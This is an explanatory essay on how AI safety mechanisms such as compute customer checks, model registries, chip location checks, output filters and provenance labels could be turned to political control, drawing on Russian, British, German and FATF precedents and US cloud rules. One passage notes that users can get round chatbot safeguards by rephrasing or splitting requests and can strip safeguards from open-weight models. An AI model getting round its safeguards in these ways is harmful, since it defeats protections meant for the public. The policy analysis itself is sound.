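# How AI safety infrastructure can become a tool of political control

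## What the safety mechanisms do and what counts as repurposing

AI safety infrastructure is the technical checks, official records and legal duties that governments and companies use, or propose to use, to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes identity checks on people who rent computing power, official lists of AI models, checks on a chip's location, filters on what a chatbot will write, and labels that record how an image was made. Each also gives its operator some power over people. A cloud company that checks its customers' identities can refuse service to a particular person, and a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions can also be set to block an account of a massacre.

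Repurposing means using a mechanism built for safety as a tool of political control. Political control is the use of state or corporate power to suppress lawful dissent, steer political opinion or punish opponents. AI can also be used for political control without any repurposing. Some governments wrote political censorship into their AI rules from the start and called it safety. Part of the literature also describes abuses that could happen but nobody has yet recorded. Confusing these cases leads to bad remedies, because a safeguard against gradual drift won't fix a system that works as its designers intended.

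### How a language model is trained and served

Much of the dispute concerns large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and use them to generate more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers collect text and remove duplicates and material they consider harmful. In pre-training, they run the text through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is usually called compute.

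Pre-training gives a model broad information, and post-training then shapes its behaviour. In the best-known post-training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated highly. This is an alignment method, a technique for making a model behave as its developer intends, whatever those intentions are.

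The provider, the company or person that offers the model to users, then builds it into a product. Providers often add a system prompt, which is hidden instructions placed before every conversation, and separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that a provider can rewrite a system prompt instantly and at negligible cost, whereas changing what a model learned in pre-training means repeating that stage, the most expensive one. Some providers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter.

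### Five mechanisms and the power each creates

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to establish who a customer is before serving them, and to keep or report the record. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government extend this practice from banks to companies that rent out compute, so that nobody could train a dangerous model or evade export controls unnoticed. Without such checks, remote use of chips can escape notice. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. BlueDot Impact describes another version of KYC, in which AI companies check their own users.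 KYC gives companies and governments the power to identify customers, which makes it easier to cut them off. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* observes that cloud companies can already measure each customer's use through ordinary billing and can restrict or stop access at any stage. The paper rightly presents this as an advantage for governance, but it would be just as useful to a government that wanted to silence a customer.

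A registry is an official list, normally kept by a public authority, on which owners must enter their chips, training runs, algorithms or models. It is meant to give policymakers information they lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. In China, a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before launching the model legally (China Media Project, 2025). A compulsory registry can thus become a licensing system, because the authority that keeps it can refuse to list someone.

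Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is, or where it cannot be. It is meant to keep advanced chips from reaching countries or buyers that export rules exclude. Depending on the design, the chip's manufacturer, an exporter or a government agency might run the check. Whoever runs it can locate a machine and, through it, perhaps the owner. The location of a workstation in a newsroom reveals much more about individuals than the location of one chip among thousands in a data centre, which reveals little about anyone.

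An output filter is any step in training or running a model that stops it from giving certain content. Developers can remove material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or screen its answers before users see them, usually to prevent it from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. The provider operates the filter, sometimes under legal orders, and can use the same techniques to suppress content on any subject.

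A provenance record is data attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how someone made or edited it. C2PA is the industry standard for signed provenance records, which users see as Content Credentials. The records are meant to counter deception with synthetic or altered pictures, sound and video. Makers of cameras, editing software and AI tools write them, and online platforms may read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says watermarks and attached data make it easier to tell whether AI produced something and which system did so, though people can forge or remove both. Provenance records also make it possible to trace a file to a tool and, if they hold enough detail, to a person.

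Customer checks, registries and location verification mostly burden those who build models or hold hardware, a fairly small and well-resourced group, unless companies extend identity checks to ordinary users. Output filters and provenance records affect anyone who asks an AI model a question or publishes a photograph. In most designs, a private company does the daily work, with the state in a background role. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for making the company's role explicit by legally requiring compute providers to help enforce AI rules.

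### How a mechanism changes purpose

The easiest change is to forbid more things. Filters and customer checks work from lists, and adding an entry takes little or no new engineering. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government could stretch a legal category such as "harmful content" in this way, possibly on the pretext of national security. In a hypothetical case, a week before an election, a government could add an opposition party's name to the file that blocks recipes for nerve agents.

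Sometimes a different authority takes over a list without changing it. Suppose an independent safety agency keeps a chip registry until a decree moves its staff and servers to the interior ministry. The rules haven't changed yet, but the people who will interpret them now answer to the ministry.

Data from a safety mechanism can also be used for other purposes while the mechanism keeps working as before. For example, police hunting the source of a leak might ask a cloud company for the identity file of every customer in the capital. The company collected those files to detect dangerous training runs, and it may have done that job well.

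Safety laws can also be repurposed when other countries copy them selectively. A parliament might translate a neighbour's law on registering models but leave out the chapter on appeals to a court. The new law would still look respectable in a table comparing national laws, because its duties would match the original's. Content rules can spread abroad even more easily. Ball and Hackemann suggest that providers may apply the strictest country's restrictions to all their users to avoid the expense of separate versions.

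Finally, officials may be able to repurpose a safety mechanism just by threatening to use it. Suppose a minister mentions to an AI company's executive over dinner that registrations come up for renewal in March, and the company stops its chatbot from answering questions about the minister's brother before then.

Some of these routes leave much more evidence than others. A decree is public, a blocklist may leak, and a request for data may turn up in court papers, but a remark over dinner leaves no record. So finding few records of intimidation is only weak evidence that it is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

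Tools built for censorship can also be repurposed for safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes how China's early AI regulations aimed to stop the technology from disrupting existing controls on information. Regulators later used the same tools for labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and safeguards for AI agents. Some of these measures would count as consumer protection anywhere.

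### A test of misuse

Every alignment method suppresses or alters some output, so the fact that a model withholds something does not by itself show misuse. Ball and Hackemann propose a deliberately narrow test, under which a use counts as misuse if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression, thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The second is that it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor do anything about them. The test is meant to capture cases that qualify on even the strictest definition, so a use that meets neither condition may still be objectionable.

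The test was written for alignment methods, but it doesn't depend on language models. A state would meet the human-rights condition if it used a chip registry to shut down an opposition newspaper's servers. A cloud company would meet the private-interest condition if it searched its identity records to find and drop customers who had criticised its owner.

The appeal to international rights is necessary because if "lawful dissent" meant whatever local law allows, a government could escape any charge of political control by outlawing the dissent first.

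The test is hard to apply when people disagree about the limits of a right. Ball and Hackemann give the example of hate speech, since societies disagree about which speech should be punishable. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for instance, and the United States does not. They concede that any assessment, even a scientific one, will reflect the assessor's own background. The Universal Declaration helps only partly, since Article 29 permits legal limits on rights for the sake of other people's rights and public order in a democratic society. A filter that enforces a hate speech law might therefore be a legitimate limit or a violation, depending on how narrow the law is, who interprets it and whether a court can review the result. Reasonable people will judge some laws differently even by these criteria.

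The private-interest condition is also imprecise. Nearly every company filters partly for its own benefit, to avoid lawsuits or keep advertisers, and calling all of that misuse would be odd. The judgment therefore has to depend mostly on whether users can see the filtering and challenge it. A published rule with an appeals process differs from an unannounced edit to a system prompt, even if both block the same sentence. Ball and Hackemann note that in the United States the First Amendment may to some extent protect private companies that slant their own models, so conduct could be lawful there and still count as misuse.

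### The two meanings of anquan

Chinese rules also raise a translation problem, because *anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this ambiguity often blurs the line between the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international debate and a much broader range of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous.

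English-language sources differ on whether to use "safety" or "security" for China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. The drafters' English title uses "security requirements". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety", on the ground that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. Bit Wise's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on an earlier draft, uses "security". Either word is defensible, but either can mislead. The standard's list of risks opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, whereas an English reader may take "safety risks" to mean something like pandemics and "security risks" to mean hackers.

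That usage has a basis in Chinese law. Article 3 of the *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2015), in DigiChina's translation, takes "political security as the foundation" of national security work, and Article 23 includes socialist core values and the initiative in ideology among the tasks. The China Media Project therefore cautions against reading the "AI safety" pledge that major Chinese developers signed in December 2024 as proof that they share Western concerns. Three analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute go further in Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, saying that the Chinese government's definition ranks the security of the regime above human wellbeing. They also fault the usual Silicon Valley definition for leaving out protection from governments.

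Reading *anquan* as a code word for censorship wherever it occurs would be just as wrong. When the Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the phrase appeared near food and drug safety and disaster prevention, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the clause was not about censorship. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework says more than its predecessor about catastrophic risks and open-source models. But Bit Wise records a change in the opposite direction. A technical document of February 2024 told developers to watch for models that replicate themselves or help with biological weapons, and the draft national standard dropped the passage. It is therefore sensible to check which risks a document lists and to put little weight on its title.

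### The case for having the mechanisms

People who defend these mechanisms worry that misuse of AI would be harder to prevent without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Ball and Hackemann are alarmed about censorship but reject a halt to alignment research. They cite reported suicides linked to chatbots with missing or faulty alignment, and the risk that an unguarded model could help criminals and terrorists.

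This worry is a stronger reason for some mechanisms than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that evidence from real-world use is limited and that users can sometimes get around safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Open-weight models are harder to control because users can remove their safeguards more easily and run them without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall them. A filter on the provider's servers cannot screen a copy running on someone else's machine, which is one reason to consider controls on chips and the companies that rent them out instead.

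## Earlier protective systems that were extended to other uses

Most AI safety mechanisms are too new to have much of a history, but four older protective systems have well-documented ones: a Russian blacklist of websites, a British filter for child abuse images, an international standard on charities, and a German law on social media. In each case, someone put the system or its text to another use, though not always a political one.

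### Russia's website blacklist

In July 2012 Russia's parliament passed a law, 139-FZ, that amended its rules on protecting children from harmful information. The law created a register of banned websites under Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. Government agencies could list pages in three categories on their own authority: child pornography, drugs and methods of suicide. Under the procedure described in *New Rules for Internet* (Richter, 2012), Roskomnadzor notified the company that hosted the page, which had 24 hours to tell the owner, who had another 24 hours to delete the page. If the owner did nothing, the host had to block the site. If the host did nothing either, internet providers had a day to block the network address, and a provider that failed could lose its licence.

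The law always covered more than child protection. An early draft would have let the government ban anything it considered dangerous to children, and Nielsen (2012) reported that legislators narrowed this after the first reading. But the final text also covered any other illegal content once a court had ruled on it. Internet companies and free-speech advocates asked for tighter wording. Officials refused, according to Nielsen's report from just before the law took effect (2012), so it remained possible to close a whole site over one page.

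Blocking websites through the courts was slow. Agentura.ru's *What did Russia block this winter* (2014), a chronicle of blocking in late 2013, lists lawsuit after lawsuit by district prosecutors against individual internet providers. Judges usually sided with the prosecutors, but each order applied only to the provider that had been sued. When a Saratov court ordered the local branch of Rostelecom to block a religious text, customers of other providers in the city could still read it. Prosecutors sometimes lost. In October 2013, Moscow's Tagansky District Court refused to make the mobile operator MTS block a Nazi website, after MTS argued that it was not responsible for the content and could not technically restrict a single site.

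Law 398-FZ of December 2013, which went from first reading to final vote in three days, removed the need for lawsuits. *Blocking Internet Allowed without Court Decision* (Richter, 2014) explains that the Prosecutor General or any of 15 deputies could now order Roskomnadzor to block calls for unauthorised protests or "extremist" activities without a judge's approval. Providers had to block the material immediately, and the owner was told afterwards. WILMAP's *Federal Law No. 139-FZ. (“Blacklist law”)*, an entry in a Stanford database on the liability of internet companies, describes the procedure as "somewhat similar" to that of 2012. Law 398-FZ took effect on 1 February 2014, and EWDN's *Russian authorities tighten screws on online media* reports at least 20 blocking decisions under it that month.

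On 13 March 2014 Russia's Prosecutor General had three opposition news sites blocked, grani.ru, ej.ru and kasparov.ru. Reuters' *Russia blocks internet sites of Putin critics* (2014) reports that the blog of Alexei Navalny, then the best-known critic of President Putin, was also blocked. According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, the prosecutor announced their entry into the "single register of banned information", which parliament had set up to protect children.

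The owners of the three news sites took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and won on every point in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), six years after the blocking. Two of the sites had written approvingly about protests in support of people on trial after a 2012 demonstration in Moscow's Bolotnaya Square, but the judges found that the prosecutor had not pointed to any passage inviting anyone to a protest. The complaint against kasparov.ru concerned a picture of a pamphlet addressed to Crimeans, which did not fit any category in the law. Roskomnadzor's notices gave only each site's domain name, so the owners did not know what to delete. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who founded kasparov.ru, guessed that the picture was the problem, replaced it and asked for the site to be unblocked, but got no reply.

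The extension required little new law because Roskomnadzor already had a register that providers were obliged to follow. Parliament only had to add a category and name an official who could use it.

Russia's blocking system faced few limits afterwards. For some years each provider did its own blocking from a list whose contents the public could learn. A 2019 law then made providers install filtering equipment under state control. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) found that software used in this equipment can update itself from the register, and that the authorities also use the equipment to block sites that the register doesn't list. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks a Record 417K Websites in 2024* (2025) gives a total of 523,000 restricted sites for that year, 85.5 per cent of them restricted without a court decision. This total isn't a measure of political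 censorship, since the tax service, which pursues gambling sites, had the longest list of any agency.

Human Rights Watch also noted that the equipment could block everything except approved sites, though the authorities were not yet using this function. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the digital ministry told hosting companies to move the sites on a "white list" of permitted resources into separate subnets. This separation would make it much easier to let through only the listed sites.

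### Britain's Cleanfeed

BT, one of Britain's main internet providers, used a filter called Cleanfeed to block customers' access to images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 a group of Hollywood studios asked the High Court in London to order BT to use the filter against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The studios had already won a case against the original site, which shut down and reopened offshore as Newzbin2.

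They used an existing law. Section 97A of the copyright act, in force since October 2003, allowed injunctions against a service provider that knew others were using its service to infringe copyright. The Law Society of Scotland's *Shooting the carrier* notes that this was still the first such case against an internet provider.

BT opposed the order, arguing that it would impose general monitoring of its customers and had too weak a legal basis to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Silicon UK reported that BT also called the order the "thin end of the wedge" and predicted hundreds more applications. Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011, and the existing child protection filter helped their case. According to a summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, one reason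 for the ruling was that BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it.

The order had limits, though. The September 2012 version, the High Court's *UK/HC10C04385/Newzbin2 BT* (2012), let the studios add new addresses simply by writing to BT, but only if their sole or main purpose was to give access to Newzbin2. Before BT completely blocked a server's IP address, the studios had to confirm that the server hosted nothing else. Either side could return to court if circumstances changed.

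BT was right that blocking orders would lead to more of them, though perhaps not about the scale. The High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014) lists further copyright orders made over three years. Providers had stopped opposing them and argued only about the wording, and the court decided most of them without a hearing. The Cartier case extended blocking to trade marks. A luxury goods group wanted the five largest providers, which had about 95 per cent of broadband users, to block six sites selling counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. Trade mark law had no equivalent of section 97A, so the judge relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. Earlier orders had been open-ended, but Stanford CIS (2014) reports that the new ones would lapse after a set period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue or the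 court renewed them.

Film studios and watchmakers benefited in these cases, none of which involved dissent or political opinion. Cleanfeed is therefore evidence that a protective filter can spread to other subjects, but not that it becomes a political tool. Critics of Apple's later plan to scan customers' photos for child abuse images made an argument similar to BT's, but about governments instead of studios.

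### Court orders compared with administrative orders

In Britain, a judge gave public reasons for blocking a named site after hearing a company that objected. In Russia, an official sent a request that the owners saw only after they had lost their readers and gone to court. Procedure alone may not explain the difference between the two countries, because they differed in many other ways in 2014, and a Russian judge with the power to refuse the request might still have granted it.

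In 2013, prosecutors had to persuade Russia's Tagansky court before MTS blocked the Nazi website, and the court turned them down. When the same court heard complaints in 2014 about the blocking of the opposition sites, the sites were already blocked. It mainly checked that a competent prosecutor had assessed them, and it rejected the complaints. The European Court criticised the Russian judges for confirming only that officials had used the discretion the law gave them, without asking whether blocking an entire site was necessary.

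I would not make too much of one court, and Russian judges granted most of the requests in Agentura.ru's chronicle. The need for their approval often delayed requests more than it stopped them. Delay still matters with news, which the European Court called "a perishable commodity", and so does having to sue every provider separately.

The British cases also show a weakness in court oversight. A court hears objections only if someone raises them, and after 2011 the internet providers had little reason to. In the Cartier case, the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, asked to make submissions on behalf of third parties whom the blocks might affect. Without an intervener like that, a judge decides an unopposed application on the papers, and the role is closer to an administrator's than to that of a judge hearing both sides.

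### Counter-terrorism rules for charities

A single authority can order a website filter to be put to a new use, while the rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) spread through national governments. FATF is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Recommendation 8, which dates from the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, asks countries to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorist financiers. FATF can't pass laws, so each government writes its own, and assessors then review how well the country complies.

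The widening therefore happened in national legislation. *FATF's Recommendation 8*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes measures imposed on the whole non-profit sector, including onerous licensing, intrusive powers of investigation and audit, and in the worst cases a duty on charities to report financial crime as banks do. Several assessments had meanwhile found that terrorist abuse of non-profits was infrequent. RUSI thinks the overreach was sometimes accidental and sometimes deliberate. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, because an overcautious finance ministry and a government that wants to harass its critics might draft the same licensing rule.

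U4, an anti-corruption research centre, compiled an overview of incidents in which governments used such laws to restrict civil society. It was looking for harm, because the overview was meant to inform a public consultation by FATF. The most persuasive evidence comes from FATF itself, which had good reason to play the problem down. In 2021 it began reviewing whether its standards were contributing to what it called the "suppression" of non-profits and human rights. When it revised the recommendation in November 2023, FATF acknowledged that countries had applied disproportionate measures, and it now requires them to fit their rules to the actual risk.

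Governments could easily over-regulate charities by putting them under heavy surveillance, because they could present this as compliance with an international obligation. They needed a statute and some inspectors, but no new technology.

FATF has since tried to deter this. Its 2023 guidance includes examples of bad practice, as the Norwegian Refugee Council's *NRC recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers for FATF* notes. In 2025 it added a complaints procedure. *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that assesses its members against these rules, says that countries, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can report a government that misapplies the standard and disrupts legitimate non-profits. It does not list charities among those who can report, though MONEYVAL has a separate channel for their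 input during evaluations. Just Security's *Rethinking Risk* welcomes the revisions but does not expect them to solve intentional misuse. That seems right, because clearer guidance mainly helps governments that misread the standard.

### Germany's platform law and its imitators

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) was meant to curb online hatred. It required social media platforms to remove illegal content within deadlines of 24 hours to a week or risk a fine. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), a report by the Danish think tank Justitia, found prominent examples of platforms removing journalism, satire and political posts in Germany, but no clear sign of a dramatic change in German online freedom. Its main concern was that other countries were imitating the law, which Justitia argued had a much worse effect abroad. The 2020 sequel, also titled *The Digital Berlin Wall*, repeated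 a count of at least 13 countries, plus the European Union, that had "adopted or proposed" similar models. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed five of the countries as not free online, and The Future of Free Speech, a Justitia project, names Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and Vietnam among them.

Copying a law requires no engineering, and the copy is easier to defend when the original came from a democracy. According to a press article reproduced by The Future of Free Speech, many of the governments that imitated the German law expressly cited it as justification. The article also describes a Turkish version that lets the government slow social media sites until they are unusable, a power well beyond fining a platform for missing a deadline.

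The count of countries that "adopted or proposed" such laws combines bills that never passed with laws in force, while the same press article describes "more than a dozen countries" as copying the law to suppress dissent. Similarity also does not prove that the German law led to the others. Russia had been blocking opposition sites for three years before NetzDG existed, and its government hardly needed a German example to censor. NetzDG plausibly supplied a respectable precedent and a convenient technique, in which the state sets a deadline and leaves the deletion to platforms.

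Courts and legislatures stopped some of the copies of Germany's NetzDG. France's constitutional court ruled that the Avia law, the French version, infringed free expression in a way that was not "necessary, suitable, and proportionate". Lewis (2023), in *The NetzDG and the Avia Law*, records that France later passed a much milder law. Malaysia repealed its law against fake news, a repeal that The Future of Free Speech's *The Digital Berlin Wall* counts among the few positive developments. Both limits came from institutions in the countries that adopted the laws, and Germany had no say in how other countries used its text.

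### Selection bias

These cases don't show how often protective systems spread to other uses. People study a filter or a register because something went wrong with it, and they have no reason to write a paper about a filter that has blocked only child abuse images for twenty years. Justitia looked for laws that resembled NetzDG, U4 looked for governments that had abused financial rules, and the European Court heard from the owners of blocked websites because they were the ones with a complaint.

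To estimate how often protective systems are extended to other uses, researchers would have to list the systems when governments or companies set them up, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them for years. None of these studies did this. The evidence here is consistent with four extensions out of five systems, which would be alarming, or four out of five hundred, which would not.

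Extensions that leave no public record are easy to miss, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Russian officials, for example, have tended to deny blocking sites that are not in the register. So the published cases may overstate how common extension is among protective systems while missing some of the worst examples.

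## Identity checks on customers for computing power and AI models

Identity checks on people who rent computing power have a much shorter history than website blacklists or charity rules. The United States has drafted the most detailed plans, but its general scheme for cloud companies has not taken effect. The drafts specify what a provider would learn about its customers and who could request that information.

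### How a check works

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would apply full identity checks only to customers who used about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. A provider can estimate how many calculations a customer has run from the chip-hours on the customer's bill, without looking at any code or data. The provider might set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who crossed it without passing the check.

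The customer would give the provider proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, the provider would also record aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. It would compare all this with official registries at home and abroad. It would ask what the compute was for but could not easily verify the answer, because training a model and running one both need a lot of chips, and some cloud services are built so that the provider cannot see the customer's data.

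Providers would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme. Some of the suggested criteria are simple, such as being on a sanctions list. Others require judgment, such as having an unclear source of funding or a director affiliated with a research institution from a "country of concern". Providers would keep records of whom they had served and refused. They would also share information with each other to catch customers who split one large job among several clouds.

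### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a much wider rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have required every American company that rents out servers or storage to run a customer identification programme, however little its customers used. Its definition of these services included free trials, proxy services and the networks that keep copies of websites close to their readers. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers and moved on before investigators caught up. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report on foreigners who trained large AI models.

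Under the proposal, a provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Americans would have to supply these details too, because the provider would need to tell who was foreign. It would verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using documents or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome. A provider might refuse customers who failed the check, monitor them more closely or eventually cut off their access. It would also need a procedure for legitimate customers who failed by mistake.

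The provider would keep the records for two years after someone last used the account or closed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose that period to give law enforcement time to obtain the records if an account came under suspicion.

A provider would also have to report a training run to the Commerce Department, and identify the customer, if it knew or had reason to know that a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists further details that the report would include, including the expected amount of compute, the start and finish dates, and the customer's history of security breaches.

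The Secretary of Commerce could also order providers to close or refuse accounts. The order could name one foreign person, or cover foreign customers in a country from which many people had misused American servers. The Secretary would first consult other departments and publish the reasons, and the order would take effect 30 days later.

Only part of this plan still has a legal basis. The training reports depended on Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to a March 2025 White House notice. The notice still cites the 2021 order on customer identity. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

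### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a bill to address a gap in export controls. An American company may need a licence to ship an advanced chip to China, but the Commerce Department does not treat renting out the same chip over the internet as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such access, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. On 30 July 2026 it was still waiting for a vote in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce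 it.

The bill does not list documents that customers must produce, but a company cannot obey a rule about foreign access without knowing which of its users are foreign. Negligence about who is using a chip is enough to meet the definition that Freshfields describes. Cloud companies would therefore have good reason to check identities even if the 2024 rule never returned.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on the department, which would choose the items, countries and uses to control. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the test is whether use of an item might seriously threaten American national security or foreign policy. "Foreign policy" can be interpreted broadly. The bill also faces pressure to widen its scope before it passes. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, recommends expanding the Senate's definition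 of cloud infrastructure, which it considers too narrow.

### Why governments want the checks

Identity checks were originally meant to address an ordinary policing problem. Foreign hackers could rent an American server under a false name, use it for an attack and drop it within days, and some foreign resellers kept no record of who these customers were. Large AI models increased the potential harm, since someone could rent the chips to train a system that automates such attacks. *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, makes a similar argument about exports, calling the bill urgently needed to enforce existing controls.

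Egan and Heim also argue that identity checks allow narrower restrictions, which should appeal to people worried about exclusion. Export rules for chips have to be blunt because nobody can recall a chip or control its use once it has been shipped. A cloud company, however, can cut off a single customer, so a government that knows who the large customers are can restrict a few of them without affecting everyone else in their country. Without that knowledge, the government would probably impose a blanket ban by nationality, which Egan and Heim advise against.

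It is less certain how well the checks would work. Some companies told the Commerce Department that capable hackers would get round them. Egan and Heim expect some customers to hide behind shell companies or split their projects to stay under the threshold, as bank customers did with the $10,000 reporting limit. They also concede that some models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons need too little compute for their scheme to detect. The checks would be most useful for identifying who is building the largest models, and less useful against careful criminals.

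### Checks by AI companies

AI companies have begun to run checks of their own. A defender and an attacker may ask a model the same question about a security flaw, so the company looks at who is asking. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets security professionals verify their identity so that they can do defensive work the company's safeguards might otherwise block. The same approach suits biology, where a vaccine researcher may need answers that a company would rather not give to everyone.

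Identity checks benefit users because the obvious alternative is to refuse everybody. But an AI company can learn more from a check than a cloud company, which sees only a customer's name and how many chip-hours they used. The AI company may be able to link the name to the customer's conversations. Its checks also apply to people who spend very little. And somebody at the company has to decide who counts as a legitimate cybersecurity defender. A bank's security team is an easy case. A freelance researcher who analyzes the spyware that governments put on journalists' phones is just as much a defender, but has no employer to vouch for them and may have made powerful enemies.

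### How the checks could serve political control

There is no documented case of a government or company using identity checks on compute customers for political control. This is weak reassurance, because the largest planned scheme never started and had no records to misuse. But its drafts do show how much would have to change for it to be used that way.

Extending the checks from foreigners to everyone would be easy. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would already have held the names, payment details and IP addresses of their American customers, so the only added step would have been to verify them. The Bureau of Industry and Security showed some awareness of this problem when it asked for comments on whether providers should securely delete data from accounts that belonged only to Americans, but it did not propose to require this.

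Defenders of the checks can reply that a high spending threshold exempts ordinary users, which is a good answer for the full check in the 2023 proposal. Very few organisations can spend $50 million on a training run, and Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far above the threshold or far below it. A local newspaper or an opposition party would be far below it.

The reply works only while the threshold stays high and applies to the whole scheme. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms might make smaller training runs dangerous and better defences might make larger ones safe. Even a fixed threshold would cover more developers each year as training runs grew. Egan and Heim also suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every cloud customer would get a light check and only the largest a thorough one. The Commerce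 rule had no spending threshold for identity checks, so even a small campaign group that rented a server for its website would have been in the files from the beginning.

The threshold for training reports would also have been easy to change, because the Secretary of Commerce could revise the technical conditions through interpretive rules, which generally need no further public comment under American law. Besides hacking, the capabilities that defined a dangerous model included "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation", and governments often disagree with their critics about what counts as either. A model that a foreign group trained to write political material could have met this definition if it was large enough.

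Denying service is a more direct use of the checks. The Commerce rule set some limits on this, including published grounds and a duty to weigh the effect on legitimate business. But its redress procedure was meant for people who had failed an identity check by mistake or had their details stolen, and it would not have helped a correctly identified customer whose country was on the list. Allison and Triolo expected allied governments to worry that Washington could order a cloud company to drop a customer without clearly explaining how it had decided. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the plan could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo point out that commercial interest may have played a part in this warning, since the French AI company Mistral had influence with Macron.

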